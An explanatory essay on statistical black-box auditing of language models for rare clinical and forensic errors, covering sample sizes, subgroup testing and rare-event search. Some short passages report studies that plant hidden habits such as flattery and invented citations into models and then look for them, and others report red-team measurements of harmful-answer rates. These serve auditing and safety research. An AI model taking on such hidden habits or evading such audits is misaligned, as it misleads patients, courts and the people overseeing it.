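# Black-Box Auditing of Large Language Models for Rare Clinical and Forensic Errors

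## What a deployer can test, and what counts as a rare error

A large language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and writes new text in reply to a written request, or prompt. Hospitals and clinics use these models to draft notes from recorded consultations, summarise records and suggest tests or treatments. Courts and forensic services use them to condense case files and help draft expert reports. Hardly any of these organisations build the model themselves; they pay a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google for the right to send text to its model and receive text back. Auditing a model here means testing it systematically for errors. The hardest errors to audit for are rare and serious. A tester may read hundreds of good answers without finding one, but a single such error can injure a patient or mislead a court.

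A *deployer* is an organisation that uses a model made by someone else. In one imaginary example, a hospital uses a commercial model to draft 200,000 consultation notes a year from transcripts of the consultations, for doctors to sign. In another, a forensic service gives the same model police files, medical records and laboratory results, and asks for a chronology that its experts will rely on in their reports.

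### What the interface shows and hides

Both organisations have *black-box access*, which means they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's weights (the numbers set in training), its internal activations (the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer) or its training data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines the term similarly and adds that most current outside evaluations use this level of access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares it to crash-testing a car without being able to inspect the components.

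A deployer can learn a lot from black-box tests. The hospital and the forensic service can both write their own prompts and reword them, run the same transcript fifty times, alter one detail of a case to see whether the answer changes, and give the same cases to a competitor's model. They also have records that outside auditors usually lack. The hospital can compare a draft note with the transcript and with what later happened to the patient, and the forensic service can check each date in a chronology against the file.

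Besides the weights, a deployer may be unable to see the probabilities a model computes for every candidate next token (a word or piece of a word), because many interfaces do not return them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that with these probabilities, a tester can estimate directly how likely an answer is, instead of asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the answer appears. A deployer may also not know the exact version of the model. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, note that commercial providers do not generally reveal which saved state of a model produced a given chat response, and a provider may replace it without notice.

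A deployer can reach a model through an application programming interface (API) or a chat website. With an API, the deployer's own software sends the text and sets the standing instructions, or system prompt. On a chat website, the vendor adds its own instructions and perhaps web search, memory of earlier conversations and safety filters, most of which the user never sees.

### Four words for what goes wrong

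A *hallucination* is a statement in the output that is false or that the source material does not support. If nobody mentions allergies during a consultation and the note reads "no known drug allergies", that is a hallucination, even if the patient has none. An *omission* is a missing fact or recommendation that a competent professional would have included, as when a patient on blood thinners reports black stools and the note leaves it out. *Bias* is a difference in answers between groups of people that nothing in the case justifies, as when the model recommends a heart tracing for a man with chest pain and antacids for a woman with the same history. A *severe error* is one that could cause serious harm to a patient or change a legal outcome if nobody caught it. A chronology that places a dead man's last sedative after his fall, when the records place it before, could qualify. Hallucinations,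 omissions and biased answers can all be severe or trivial.

The scoping review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (Heydari and Alavi, 2026) found no consensus on what "hallucination" covers, which makes rates hard to compare across studies. Studies also differ in what they check outputs against. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of discharge instructions, counts clinical information as hallucinated if the reference text neither contains nor implies it, so a true fact that the reference omits could count as an error. These differences may help explain why the hallucination rates cited in *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, range from 1.47% to 61.6%.

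The lower figure matches a result in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). Doctors checked 12,999 sentences in 450 generated notes against the transcripts and found 191 hallucinated sentences, or 1.47%. They classed 84 of these as major, meaning that the error could change diagnosis or management if left uncorrected. Those 84 are 0.65% of sentences but amount to about one for every five notes, so a deployer needs to know the denominator to interpret a published rate.

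A deployer also needs a rule for deciding which errors are severe. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 100 specialist consultations and had three physicians rate each possible action on a nine-point scale that combines appropriateness with the World Health Organization's tiers of harm. An error counted as severe only if all three rated it so. In the 2026 version of the study, individual AI systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. Strict grading may explain part of that share, because the automatic grader often scored an action as missing when the answer only implied it. The error rates also come from selected, difficult cases and do not measure how often patients are harmed on a ward.

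Devanand, Verghese and colleagues (2026) instead set the level of concern by task. In *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care*, they rank uses by the consequences of an error and whether anyone could reverse it, regardless of how sophisticated the model is. They put drug dosing in the highest tier and drafting discharge summaries in the lowest, because they consider errors in the lowest tier easy to spot and undo. That tier seems too low for discharge summaries, because a doctor can see an invented drug on the page but would have to remember a missing one or go back to the chart to find it.

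### Three ways for an error to be rare

An error can be rare because the input that triggers it is rare. A hospital sees few patients with acute porphyria, an inherited disorder in which certain common drugs can set off dangerous attacks. A model may mishandle nearly every porphyria case, yet the error will appear in very few notes. Adding ordinary test cases is a slow way to find such an error, so the tester has to look for porphyria cases or write some. Inputs that are rare in testing can also be common in use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow but whose owner lives where it snows on nearly every trip.

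In other cases, an ordinary input produces a rare output. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so one transcript might yield a sound note 999 times and a note with the wrong dose once. A tester can find that error only by running the same transcript repeatedly. Answers to everyday questions vary a good deal. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) put 50 patients' questions to GPT-5.3 three times each in April 2026. On average, two answers to the same question shared about 65% of the clinical concepts that either one added, even when both came through the same route. These differences are not necessarily errors, but variation this large leaves room for an error to appear in some answers and not others.

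An error can be rare overall but common in one group of patients. Suppose the model makes a serious mistake in 30% of notes for patients who speak through an interpreter and in 0.5% of all other notes. If interpreter patients account for 1% of notes, the overall rate is 0.01 × 30% + 0.99 × 0.5%, or about 0.8%, which looks unremarkable. Even if the hospital's test set already includes interpreter cases, nobody will notice the problem until someone counts them separately.

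Rare errors still matter. If 0.1% of the hospital's 200,000 notes a year contain a severe error, that is 200 notes, or about four a week. If doctors catch nine out of ten before signing, 20 still go into patients' records. A pilot study of 100 notes would most likely contain none of these errors. At the same rate, a forensic service that writes 2,000 reports a year would produce two with a severe error, and either could affect whether someone goes to prison.

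### Why a benchmark score does not answer the question

Developers publish scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. These scores aren't enough to judge the risk of deployment, partly because each one averages over cases. From a score of 95%, a deployer can't tell whether the remaining 5% are minor errors or fatal ones, or whether they all affect the same kind of patient.

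The benchmark also usually tests the bare model, while the doctor or expert uses a product that adds prompts, document search and an interface. Between March and May 2026, Wang and colleagues sent identical questions from nine benchmarks to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems, both by API and through the chat websites. On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher by API, and agreement between repeated runs was 2.1 points higher. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the gap between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 when both ran through the API. Adding publicly circulated versions of the vendors' system prompts to the API requests, or changing the sampling and reasoning settings, did not reliably close the gap between the API and the websites.

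A deployer can't correct for the difference between API and website results by subtracting a few points, because the difference does not always run in the same direction. In answer to the health questions that Pu and colleagues collected, GPT-5.3 wrote easier text on the ChatGPT website than through the API, but GPT-5.4 wrote harder text on the website. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots behave in conversations with signs of delusion, found that the older ChatGPT-4o referred users to help 40 times more often on the website than through the API. With ChatGPT-5 the gap was much smaller, and the website version behaved worse. Wu and colleagues entered some of their cases into medical products by hand in April and May 2026, and every product they could also test by API scored lower by hand. The API tests came slightly later, so updates may explain part of that difference.

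A hospital that connects its own software to the API avoids the vendor's chat website, but its own prompt becomes part of the product. Asgari and colleagues ran the same 25 transcripts through different set-ups. Rewriting the prompt and the note template cut major hallucinations from 4 to 1 and major omissions from 24 to 10. In another set-up, the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. Major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25, and major omissions from 24 to 47. With only 25 transcripts, the ratios are imprecise, but the hospital could not have predicted either change from a published benchmark.

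### Is black-box access enough?

Some researchers doubt that outside testing can ever be adequate. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) make the best-known case for this view in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They contrast black-box access with *white-box* access to the model's weights and activations, and with "outside-the-box" access to documentation, training data and the developer's internal test results. Their main argument is that there are far too many possible inputs to test them all, so testing can prove that a failure exists but cannot, without further assumptions, prove that none does. They add that the choice of test questions biases the results, that a tester cannot separate the model from the filters around it, that a model's explanations of its answers often don't reflect how it reached them, and that finding a fault from outside does little to help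 repair it.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* emphasizes that inspecting the training data and training procedure does not settle how the finished system behaves, because the same data and procedure can produce many different models. The auditor has to query the system to find out. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum necessary for an audit and leaves open what else a particular audit may require.

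A deployer's question is narrower than the one Casper and colleagues had in mind. The hospital wants to know how often the notes from its own consultations contain severe errors. It could not retrain the model even if someone found the faulty component, though it can change the prompt, add a check, switch vendors or stop using the model. The objection about repair therefore matters less here. The objection about guarantees still applies in full, because the hospital can estimate the error rate and set an upper bound on it but cannot show that it is zero.

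Later experiments suggest that what an auditor needs depends on the goal of the audit. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied how much of a model an automated auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how much computing power it had. When the auditor estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 if it had enough computing power, while more access to the model's internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense, since the gap is a property of the outputs. When the task was to detect a developer passing off the model's response to one input as its response to another, an auditor who saw only final predictions did no better than chance, however many queries it made. Both experiments used small artificial classifiers with five inputs, so the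 general pattern is more informative than the exact numbers.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, used real patient data to train models that predict the outcome of stroke. They planted one flaw in each of 24 copies, such as a risk estimate that was far too low for a subgroup of 6% to 13% of patients. GPT-6 Astra, which could only query the models, found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. But it also reported many other problems, and 60% of the reports that a program could check failed the check. Each prediction model had 25 inputs, which is a much smaller space to search than free text.

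In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained hidden habits, such as flattery or inventing citations, into versions of Llama 3.3 70B and had an AI investigator look for them. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best black-box tool, in which a helper model wrote many varied text openings for the target to continue. Tools that read the model's internals did less well. This is encouraging for deployers, but the best black-box tool needs an interface that accepts raw text outside the chat format.

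These results concern two different tasks, estimating a quantity and discovering failures. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) distinguishes the two and treats a fairness audit as estimation with a stated uncertainty. Black-box access works well for estimation but less well for discovery, and a deployer worried about rare errors has to do both.

Srivastava derives a lower bound on how far an estimated error rate can be off when the test cases differ from the real ones. Let ε be the share of cases in the test pool with some troublesome feature, δ the share in actual use, *m* the number of test cases drawn at random from the pool, and *L* the difference in error rate that the feature makes. Then for any method of estimating the real error rate, there is some model for which the estimate is off on average by at least (δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)^*m*. Suppose a hospital tests 100 cases from a pool in which one in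 1,000 involves an interpreter, then opens a clinic where 20% of patients need one. If the model always fails on such cases and never on others, *L* is 1 and the bound is 0.05 × 0.905, or about 4.5 percentage points, which is 45 times a target of 0.1%.

The proof assumes that the tester has no access to cases from actual use. This is often true of an outside auditor, but a hospital using the model can draw test cases from last month's consultations. For estimating the hospital's own error rate, these cases may be more useful than access to the model's weights. The hospital keeps this advantage only if it keeps drawing new cases, and a clinic that has not opened yet has no consultations to draw from.

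## How many cases it takes to find a rare error

A hospital that can draw test cases from its own consultations still has to decide how many to check. Suppose a share *p* of its notes contain a severe error and a doctor checks *n* notes chosen at random. Each note is free of severe errors with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* are free of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one severe error is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

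If *p* is 0.1%, or one note in 1,000, the chance of finding at least one error is 9.5% in 100 notes, 63% in 1,000 and 95% in 3,000. A sample of 1,000 contains one error on average, but 37% contain none because others contain two or more. These figures assume that the doctor recognises every severe error, and an audit has to test that assumption too.

A model is more likely to fail on some notes than on others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives the chance of at least one failure over *n* prompts as 1 − ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ is the chance of failure on prompt *i*. If the doctor picks notes at random and checks one output for each, the simpler formula still works, because only the average of these chances matters. It becomes inaccurate when a tester runs the same few cases many times.

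### What a clean audit rules out

If the doctor checks *n* notes and finds no severe error, the usual upper limit on the true rate is the rate *U* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring, so (1 − *U*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *U*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small rates, ln(1 − *U*) is close to −*U*, so *U* is about 3/*n*, a result called the *rule of three*. A clean audit of 3,000 notes therefore puts a 95% upper limit of about 0.1% on the error rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, and *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) both calculate that the exact number needed for a 0.1% limit is 2,995. The 95% means that fewer than 5% of such audits would come out clean if the true rate were above the limit, not that this model has a 95% chance of being safe.

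Surgeons have faced the same problem. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied the rule from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand to published series of keyhole operations. None of the series reported a major vascular injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper limit on the risk still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series.

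A clean run, meaning one with no failures, is more useful for telling high failure rates apart than low ones. Kaur, who works at a security company, uses the example of AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts. A clean run on these prompts multiplies the odds that the failure rate is 0.5% rather than 1% by almost 14. It barely helps to tell 0.05% from 0.1%, because a model that fails 0.1% of the time would still have a clean run 59% of the time.

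A small organisation may not have enough cases to test whether it meets a strict target. The forensic service could check all 2,000 of its yearly reports, find no errors, and still only be able to put an upper bound of 0.15% on the error rate for future reports.

### Small groups in a large sample

An audit that finds no severe errors in 3,000 random records can still miss a high error rate in a small group of patients. If 2% of patients speak through an interpreter, the sample will contain about 60 of their records, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/60, or 5%, on their error rate. Of the hospital's 200,000 notes a year, 4,000 would belong to these patients, and a 5% error rate would mean 200 severe errors among them. The audit's overall limit of 0.1% also allows 200 severe errors a year across the whole hospital, so all of them could be in interpreter patients' notes without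 contradicting the audit.

Drug regulators already expect companies to use the rule of three when a trial records no cases of a side effect. The review *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to age and gender subgroups. A hospital can do the same calculation for every group it cares about before starting the audit.

The hospital would have to check about 150,000 randomly drawn records to get 3,000 from interpreter patients. *Stratified sampling* requires far fewer checks. The hospital divides its records into groups, or strata, and draws a chosen number at random from each. If it still checked a total of 3,000 records, it could *oversample* interpreter patients by taking 600 of their records and 2,400 from everyone else. If none contained errors, the limit for interpreter patients would fall from 5% to 0.5%, and the limit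 for the others would rise only slightly, from about 0.10% to 0.125%.

Oversampling distorts the overall error rate, so the hospital has to weight the results to match its real mix of patients. Suppose the doctors find 12 severe errors in the 600 interpreter records and 2 in the other 2,400. Dividing 14 by 3,000 gives 0.47%, which is far too high because interpreter patients are 20% of the sample but only 2% of the hospital's patients. Weighting each group's rate by its real share gives 0.02 × 2% + 0.98 × 0.083%, or about 0.12%.

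Another way to get this answer is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which weights each record by the number of notes it represents. An interpreter record represents 4,000/600, or 6.7 notes, and any other record represents 196,000/2,400, or 81.7. The 14 errors then represent about 243 errors in 200,000 notes. Two of the 14 account for two-thirds of the estimated total, so the overall rate is less certain than a count of 14 suggests.

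Strata can also be based on a classifier's output instead of patient groups. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a text classifier whose developers divided items into ten strata by predicted probability, sampled 60 from each and weighted the results. In simulations, the variance of estimated recall (the share of true cases that the classifier finds) was almost three times smaller than with random sampling. A hospital could likewise sample more of the notes that an automatic checker flags, provided it also samples the rest.

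Weighting only works if the hospital knows each record's chance of selection and no record has a chance of zero. Records that reach a reviewer because someone complained don't meet this condition. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) simulated the problem with chatbot answers that users had rated. They sampled rejected answers at about twice the rate of others, then analysed the sample as if it were random. The bias did not shrink as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

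For groups with very few records, Kawano and colleagues use a statistical model that pulls each group's estimate towards the value predicted from the other groups, with a stronger pull when the group has less data. This made the estimates more accurate overall on both datasets they tried, but it is risky in a search for rare failures. If the language model fails badly in one small group, the adjustment will tend to make that group look more like the rest. The hospital should therefore also report the group's raw count and an upper limit calculated from that group's data alone.

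### New cases or more repeats

Suppose the forensic service runs each of 30 test files 100 times. The 3,000 answers are not 3,000 independent observations. If the model always misdates events in files with an unusual layout, and one file in 1,000 has that layout, the chance that at least one of the 30 test files has it is 1 − 0.999^30, or 3%. Rerunning the same files can't raise that chance. If instead the model had a 0.1% chance of making an error on each run of any file, the 3,000 answers would have a 95% chance of containing at least one error.

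Most errors probably lie between these extremes. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the share of variation in the results that comes from differences between cases rather than between repeats of the same case. With *m* answers per case, clustering multiplies the variance of the estimated error rate by about 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, a factor called the *design effect*. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces this factor to Kish's 1965 work on surveys. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives a rough effective sample size.

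Measured values of ρ can be large. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention by name, ρ was 0.258 across 2,400 answers, with 20 for each prompt. Those answers carried about as much information as 407 independent ones. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 99 programming problems and found a median ρ of 0.744. On average, about 80% of the problems had the same result in all five runs. Treating every run as independent made confidence intervals for performance on new problems about half as wide as they should have been.

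At these two values of ρ, the forensic service's 3,000 answers would be worth about 113 and 40 independent ones. Neither study measured rare errors in case files, so the service would need a pilot to estimate its own ρ. Kaur also warns against putting an effective sample size into the exact formula for a confidence limit, and recommends a statistical model that represents the clustering directly. A cruder but safe option is to count files instead of answers. If none of the 30 files produces an error in 100 runs, at most about 10% of similar files would produce one in that many runs.

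Clustering can arise without any repeats. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes a medical triage test set in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, with 17,942 rows generated from nine sentences. The paper's acceptance check counts sentences, and it returned no verdict on that set. Notes about one patient or by one doctor may also share errors. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that accounting for questions that share a passage could triple the standard error of a reading test.

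Whether to pay for new cases or for repeat runs depends on their costs. Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of runs per case as √(*μc*/*σ*²*g*), where *μ* is the average variance between runs of the same case, *σ*² is the variance between cases, *c* is the cost of obtaining a case and *g* is the cost of one run. On their problems, a second run was worthwhile only if a new problem cost more than about 3.5 times as much as a run. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. Differences between questions explained about 80% of the variance, and the best plan added new questions before rewordings of the prompt.

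For the hospital, *g* includes the doctor's time to check the answer. Transcripts are plentiful, and checking a repeat run takes almost as long as checking a new note, so the hospital should use its budget for new notes. The forensic service may need days to prepare a file with an agreed chronology, but a program can compare the dates in each answer with almost no effort, so it makes sense to run each file several times.

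Repeating a case also shows how often a model fails on it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When the model always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Their faster method for estimating these risks needs the model's weights, so a deployer who lacks them has to rely on repeats or on adaptive search, which uses earlier results to choose the next test.

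### When the audit finds a few errors

The textbook confidence interval for a percentage relies on a normal approximation that fails when errors are few. For 3 errors in 3,000 notes, it runs from −0.01% to 0.21%, although a rate can't be negative. If the audit finds no errors, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the true error rate is certain to be zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one instead. They consider the exact Clopper-Pearson interval, which Kaur prefers, wider than necessary. For 3 errors in 3,000, Wilson gives 0.03% to 0.29% and Clopper-Pearson 0.02% to 0.29%, so the choice hardly affects the upper limit, which is the part a safety decision depends on.

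The rule of three can be extended to audits that find errors by replacing the 3 in 3/*n* with about 4.7 for one error, 6.3 for two or 7.8 for three. One error in 3,000 notes therefore raises the upper limit from 0.10% to 0.16%. To keep the limit below 0.1% with one error, the hospital would have needed about 4,750 notes. It should fix the number of notes and the number of errors it will tolerate before it starts. If it keeps adding notes until the limit falls far enough, the model gets several chances to pass and the limit no longer has 95% confidence.

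An audit that allows no errors needs the fewest cases, but it fails many good models. If a model's true error rate is half the target, it passes the smallest such audit only 22% of the time, as *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates for a target of 1%. An audit's *power* is its chance of showing that the error rate is below the target when it is. Bayizere calculates that 368 cases without an error would show that his triage system labels critical cases as routine less than 1% of the time. For 80% power, he needs 720 cases if the true rate is 0.2% and 2,470 if it is 0.5%. He uses a two-sided 95% interval, which is stricter than the one-sided limits above.

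Comparing two models takes even more cases. Kaur calculates that it takes about 3,679 cases per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 1% to 0.5%. The same formula gives about 37,000 for a fall from 0.1% to 0.05%. Miller shows that giving both models the same cases usually reduces the number needed, because the models tend to do poorly on the same ones.

### Many subgroups and "no difference"

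A hospital that tests 20 subgroups separately, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. Similarly, 20 separate 95% upper limits are unlikely to all hold. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 groups, *n* cases in each and no errors found, each upper limit rises from about 3/*n* to about 6/*n*, so the hospital needs twice as many cases per group to reach the same limit. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the zero-event formula for any significance level. The same correction applies when the hospital tests for several types of error, such as wrong doses and missing allergies.

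The *Benjamini-Hochberg* procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups it flags. Each group has a p-value, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. The tester ranks the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank *k* whose p-value is at most 5% × *k*/*m*, and flags every group up to that rank. This seems a good choice for screening, where a false alarm only means drawing another sample. To promise that every group is below a limit, a hospital needs Bonferroni or something equally strict.

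Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, used the procedure to audit simulated risk models for 16 diseases across 15 patient characteristics. The correlation between how often a characteristic reached significance and the size of its gap in error rates was 0.56. It rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest one the audit could detect. A list of significant differences therefore partly reflects which groups were large enough to test. Roy and colleagues also point out that finding no significant difference can mean that no disparity exists, that the audit looked at the wrong features, or that the group was too small.

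To show that two groups have practically equal error rates, a deployer needs an *equivalence test*. It chooses the largest difference it would accept, called the margin, and then calculates a confidence interval for the difference, usually at 90%. It declares the groups equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin. Suppose doctors find 20 errors in 2,000 notes for each of two groups. The observed difference is zero, but the interval runs from about −0.5 to +0.5 percentage points, which shows equivalence for a margin of 1 point but not for a margin of 0.25. If doctors instead found no errors in 60 records from interpreter patients and 2,940 other records, an ordinary test would also show no difference, even though the error rate for interpreter patients could be nearly 5%.

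### Sample sizes for planning

The table uses one-sided 95% limits and rounded figures, and it assumes independent cases with one answer each. The power and equivalence rows use 80% power.

| Goal | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 0.01% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Have a 95% chance of seeing an error at this rate, or show that the rate is lower if none appears | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Show that the rate is lower although one error appears | 475 | 4,750 | 47,500 |
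| Show that the rate is lower when it is really half as high, tolerating up to 12 errors | 1,950 | 19,500 | 195,000 |
| Show that the rate is lower in each of 20 subgroups, with no errors (cases per subgroup) | 600 | 6,000 | 60,000 |
| Show that the rate is lower in a subgroup of 2% of patients, with no errors in it, by random sampling alone | 15,000 | 150,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Detect that a second model has half this error rate (cases per model) | 3,700 | 37,000 | 371,000 |
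| Show that two groups with this rate differ by less than half of it (cases per group) | 6,800 | 68,500 | 685,000 |

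## Searching for rare failures with fewer queries

The sample sizes above assume that the tester draws cases at random, so nearly all the queries test cases the model handles well. A tester who picks cases likely to cause failures will usually find them much sooner, but can't tell from the results how common failures are in real use. Suppose the hospital writes 200 transcripts in which a patient mentions an allergy in passing, and 20 of the resulting notes leave it out. The 10% failure rate holds only for transcripts like these. The hospital can expect 20 such notes a year if one real consultation in 1,000 is like them, and 2,000 if one in ten is.

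*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) distinguishes exploration, which is finding failures, from estimation. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) makes the same distinction between red teaming, which is attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and measuring how often a failure occurs. Several recent methods attempt both by steering the tests towards failures and recording how far they have steered, so that they can correct for the steering afterwards.

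### Reaching a rare failure in steps

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) introduced RARETRAP, which needs only prompts and answers. RARETRAP adapts *subset simulation*, a method Au and Beck published in 2001 for estimating small failure probabilities in engineering. Subset simulation splits one very unlikely event into a series of moderately unlikely ones.

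The tester needs a random prompt generator that gives every prompt a definite probability, and a score for the severity of each answer. The tester might draw 100 prompts, score the answers and keep the ten prompts with the highest scores. The lowest of those ten scores becomes the first threshold, which about 10% of prompts pass. The tester then makes small random changes to the ten prompts until there are 100 again. If the answer to a changed prompt scores below the threshold, the tester counts the old prompt again instead. The rule for accepting changes also favours prompts that the generator would produce more often, so the new set approximates a random sample of all prompts above the threshold. The top ten of this set give a higher threshold, and the process repeats until at least 10% of a set reaches the target score.

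The estimated probability of reaching the target is

*p*₀^(*m* − 1) × *n*_F / *N*

where *p*₀ is the share kept at each threshold, *m* − 1 is the number of thresholds passed, *N* is the number of prompts in a set and *n*_F is the number in the last set that reach the target. If *p*₀ is 0.1, the search passes three thresholds and 30 of the last 100 prompts reach the target, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.3, or 0.0003. Each new set reuses its ten survivors, so the search takes 100 + 3 × 90 = 370 queries. Random sampling would need about 10,000 queries to find three such failures on average.

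Neither estimate would be precise. With three expected failures, random sampling has a standard error of about 58% of the true rate. Subset simulation would have a standard error of about 54% if the prompts in each set were independent, but they are all generated from ten survivors, so the real error is larger. Eshra and colleagues used sets of 1,000, which would reduce the 54% to about 17%, but the same search would then take 3,700 queries.

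Their generator draws 200 random numbers and converts them into 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a small surrogate model. The resulting prompts are unreadable strings of characters from several scripts. They scored severity by either the length of the answer or how much it repeated itself. The main targets were 20,000 tokens for length and 0.99 out of 1 for repetition.

With the same surrogate throughout, the estimated chance of an overlong answer across ten open-weight (publicly downloadable) models ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. Eshra and colleagues tested two frontier models on length only. Using 1,900 queries, they estimated that GPT-5.4 reached 20,000 tokens on 1.3% of prompts. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, they used 3,700 queries and estimated 0.03%. Nearly every GPT-5.4 answer that hit the limit had no visible text because hidden reasoning had used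 all the available tokens.

In four settings, Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with random sampling, and the average of five RARETRAP runs fell within the random-sampling 95% interval each time. They make no claim about accuracy for rarer events. A bigger difficulty is that the probability depends on the prompt generator. When they swapped one surrogate for another, the estimated chance of repetitive output from Qwen3.8-27B fell from 5% to 0.09%. They therefore present their figures as "controlled reference measures" for comparing models, not as estimates of how often users will see the behaviour.

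### Learning which details cause failures

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (May 2026), Kim, Gu and colleagues replaced names and numbers in school maths problems with slots, which gave about 100,000 readable versions of each problem. Errors clustered heavily. On a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, came from versions in which two-sevenths of the golf balls were blue. In two other examples, single slot values accounted for 81% and 86% of failures.

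The search uses the *cross-entropy method*. It starts by choosing all slot values equally often, and after each round it shifts toward the values that appeared in failures. A final sample gives the failure rate. Each failure is weighted by the version's original probability divided by its probability in the final sample. This correction, called *importance sampling*, works like the Horvitz-Thompson weights for oversampled interpreter patients.

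In the best case, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the method needed 156 times fewer queries than uniform sampling for the same precision. On one template with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it needed about 4 times fewer when a majority vote of four answers decided each case and 16 times fewer with a vote of sixteen. Voting filters out occasional slips and leaves the errors caused by particular inputs, which are the ones the method can learn from. The method must also find a failure before it can learn anything. Kim and colleagues reported no results for model-template combinations with too few failures.

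### Extrapolating from the worst cases

A test can also help predict failures too rare to appear in it. Jones and colleagues estimate each query's chance of producing the unwanted behaviour and fit a line to the ten highest chances, suitably transformed. *Extreme value theory*, the statistics of maxima, suggests that if *p* is the highest failure chance among *n* queries, −ln(−ln *p*) should rise linearly with the logarithm of *n*. The value of −ln *p* then shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

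Suppose the worst of 100 transcripts has a 0.1% chance of producing a severe error and the worst of 1,000 has a 1% chance. Then −ln *p* has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in transcripts, it reaches 3.1 for 10,000 transcripts, a 4.6% chance, and 2.0 for 100,000, a 13% chance. Among 100,000 transcripts, the hospital should therefore expect at least one on which the model would make a severe error in about 13% of runs.

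Most of the published tests, from February 2025, relied on token probabilities, which many interfaces do not return, and the tests used Claude 3 and 3.5 models that Anthropic has since replaced. When results from at most 1,000 queries were used to forecast failures across as many as 90,000, the predicted failure chance of the worst query was off by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 powers of ten), although 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error was a factor of 6 to 7 for the share of queries that fail more often than a chosen level, and about 20 for the chance of at least one failure across all queries.

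The forecasts for the worst query were too low 34% of the time. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) argues that tests of forecasting methods should be able to penalise underestimates and overestimates differently, because an underestimate can hide a real failure while an overestimate wastes auditing effort. A hospital should worry more about underestimates.

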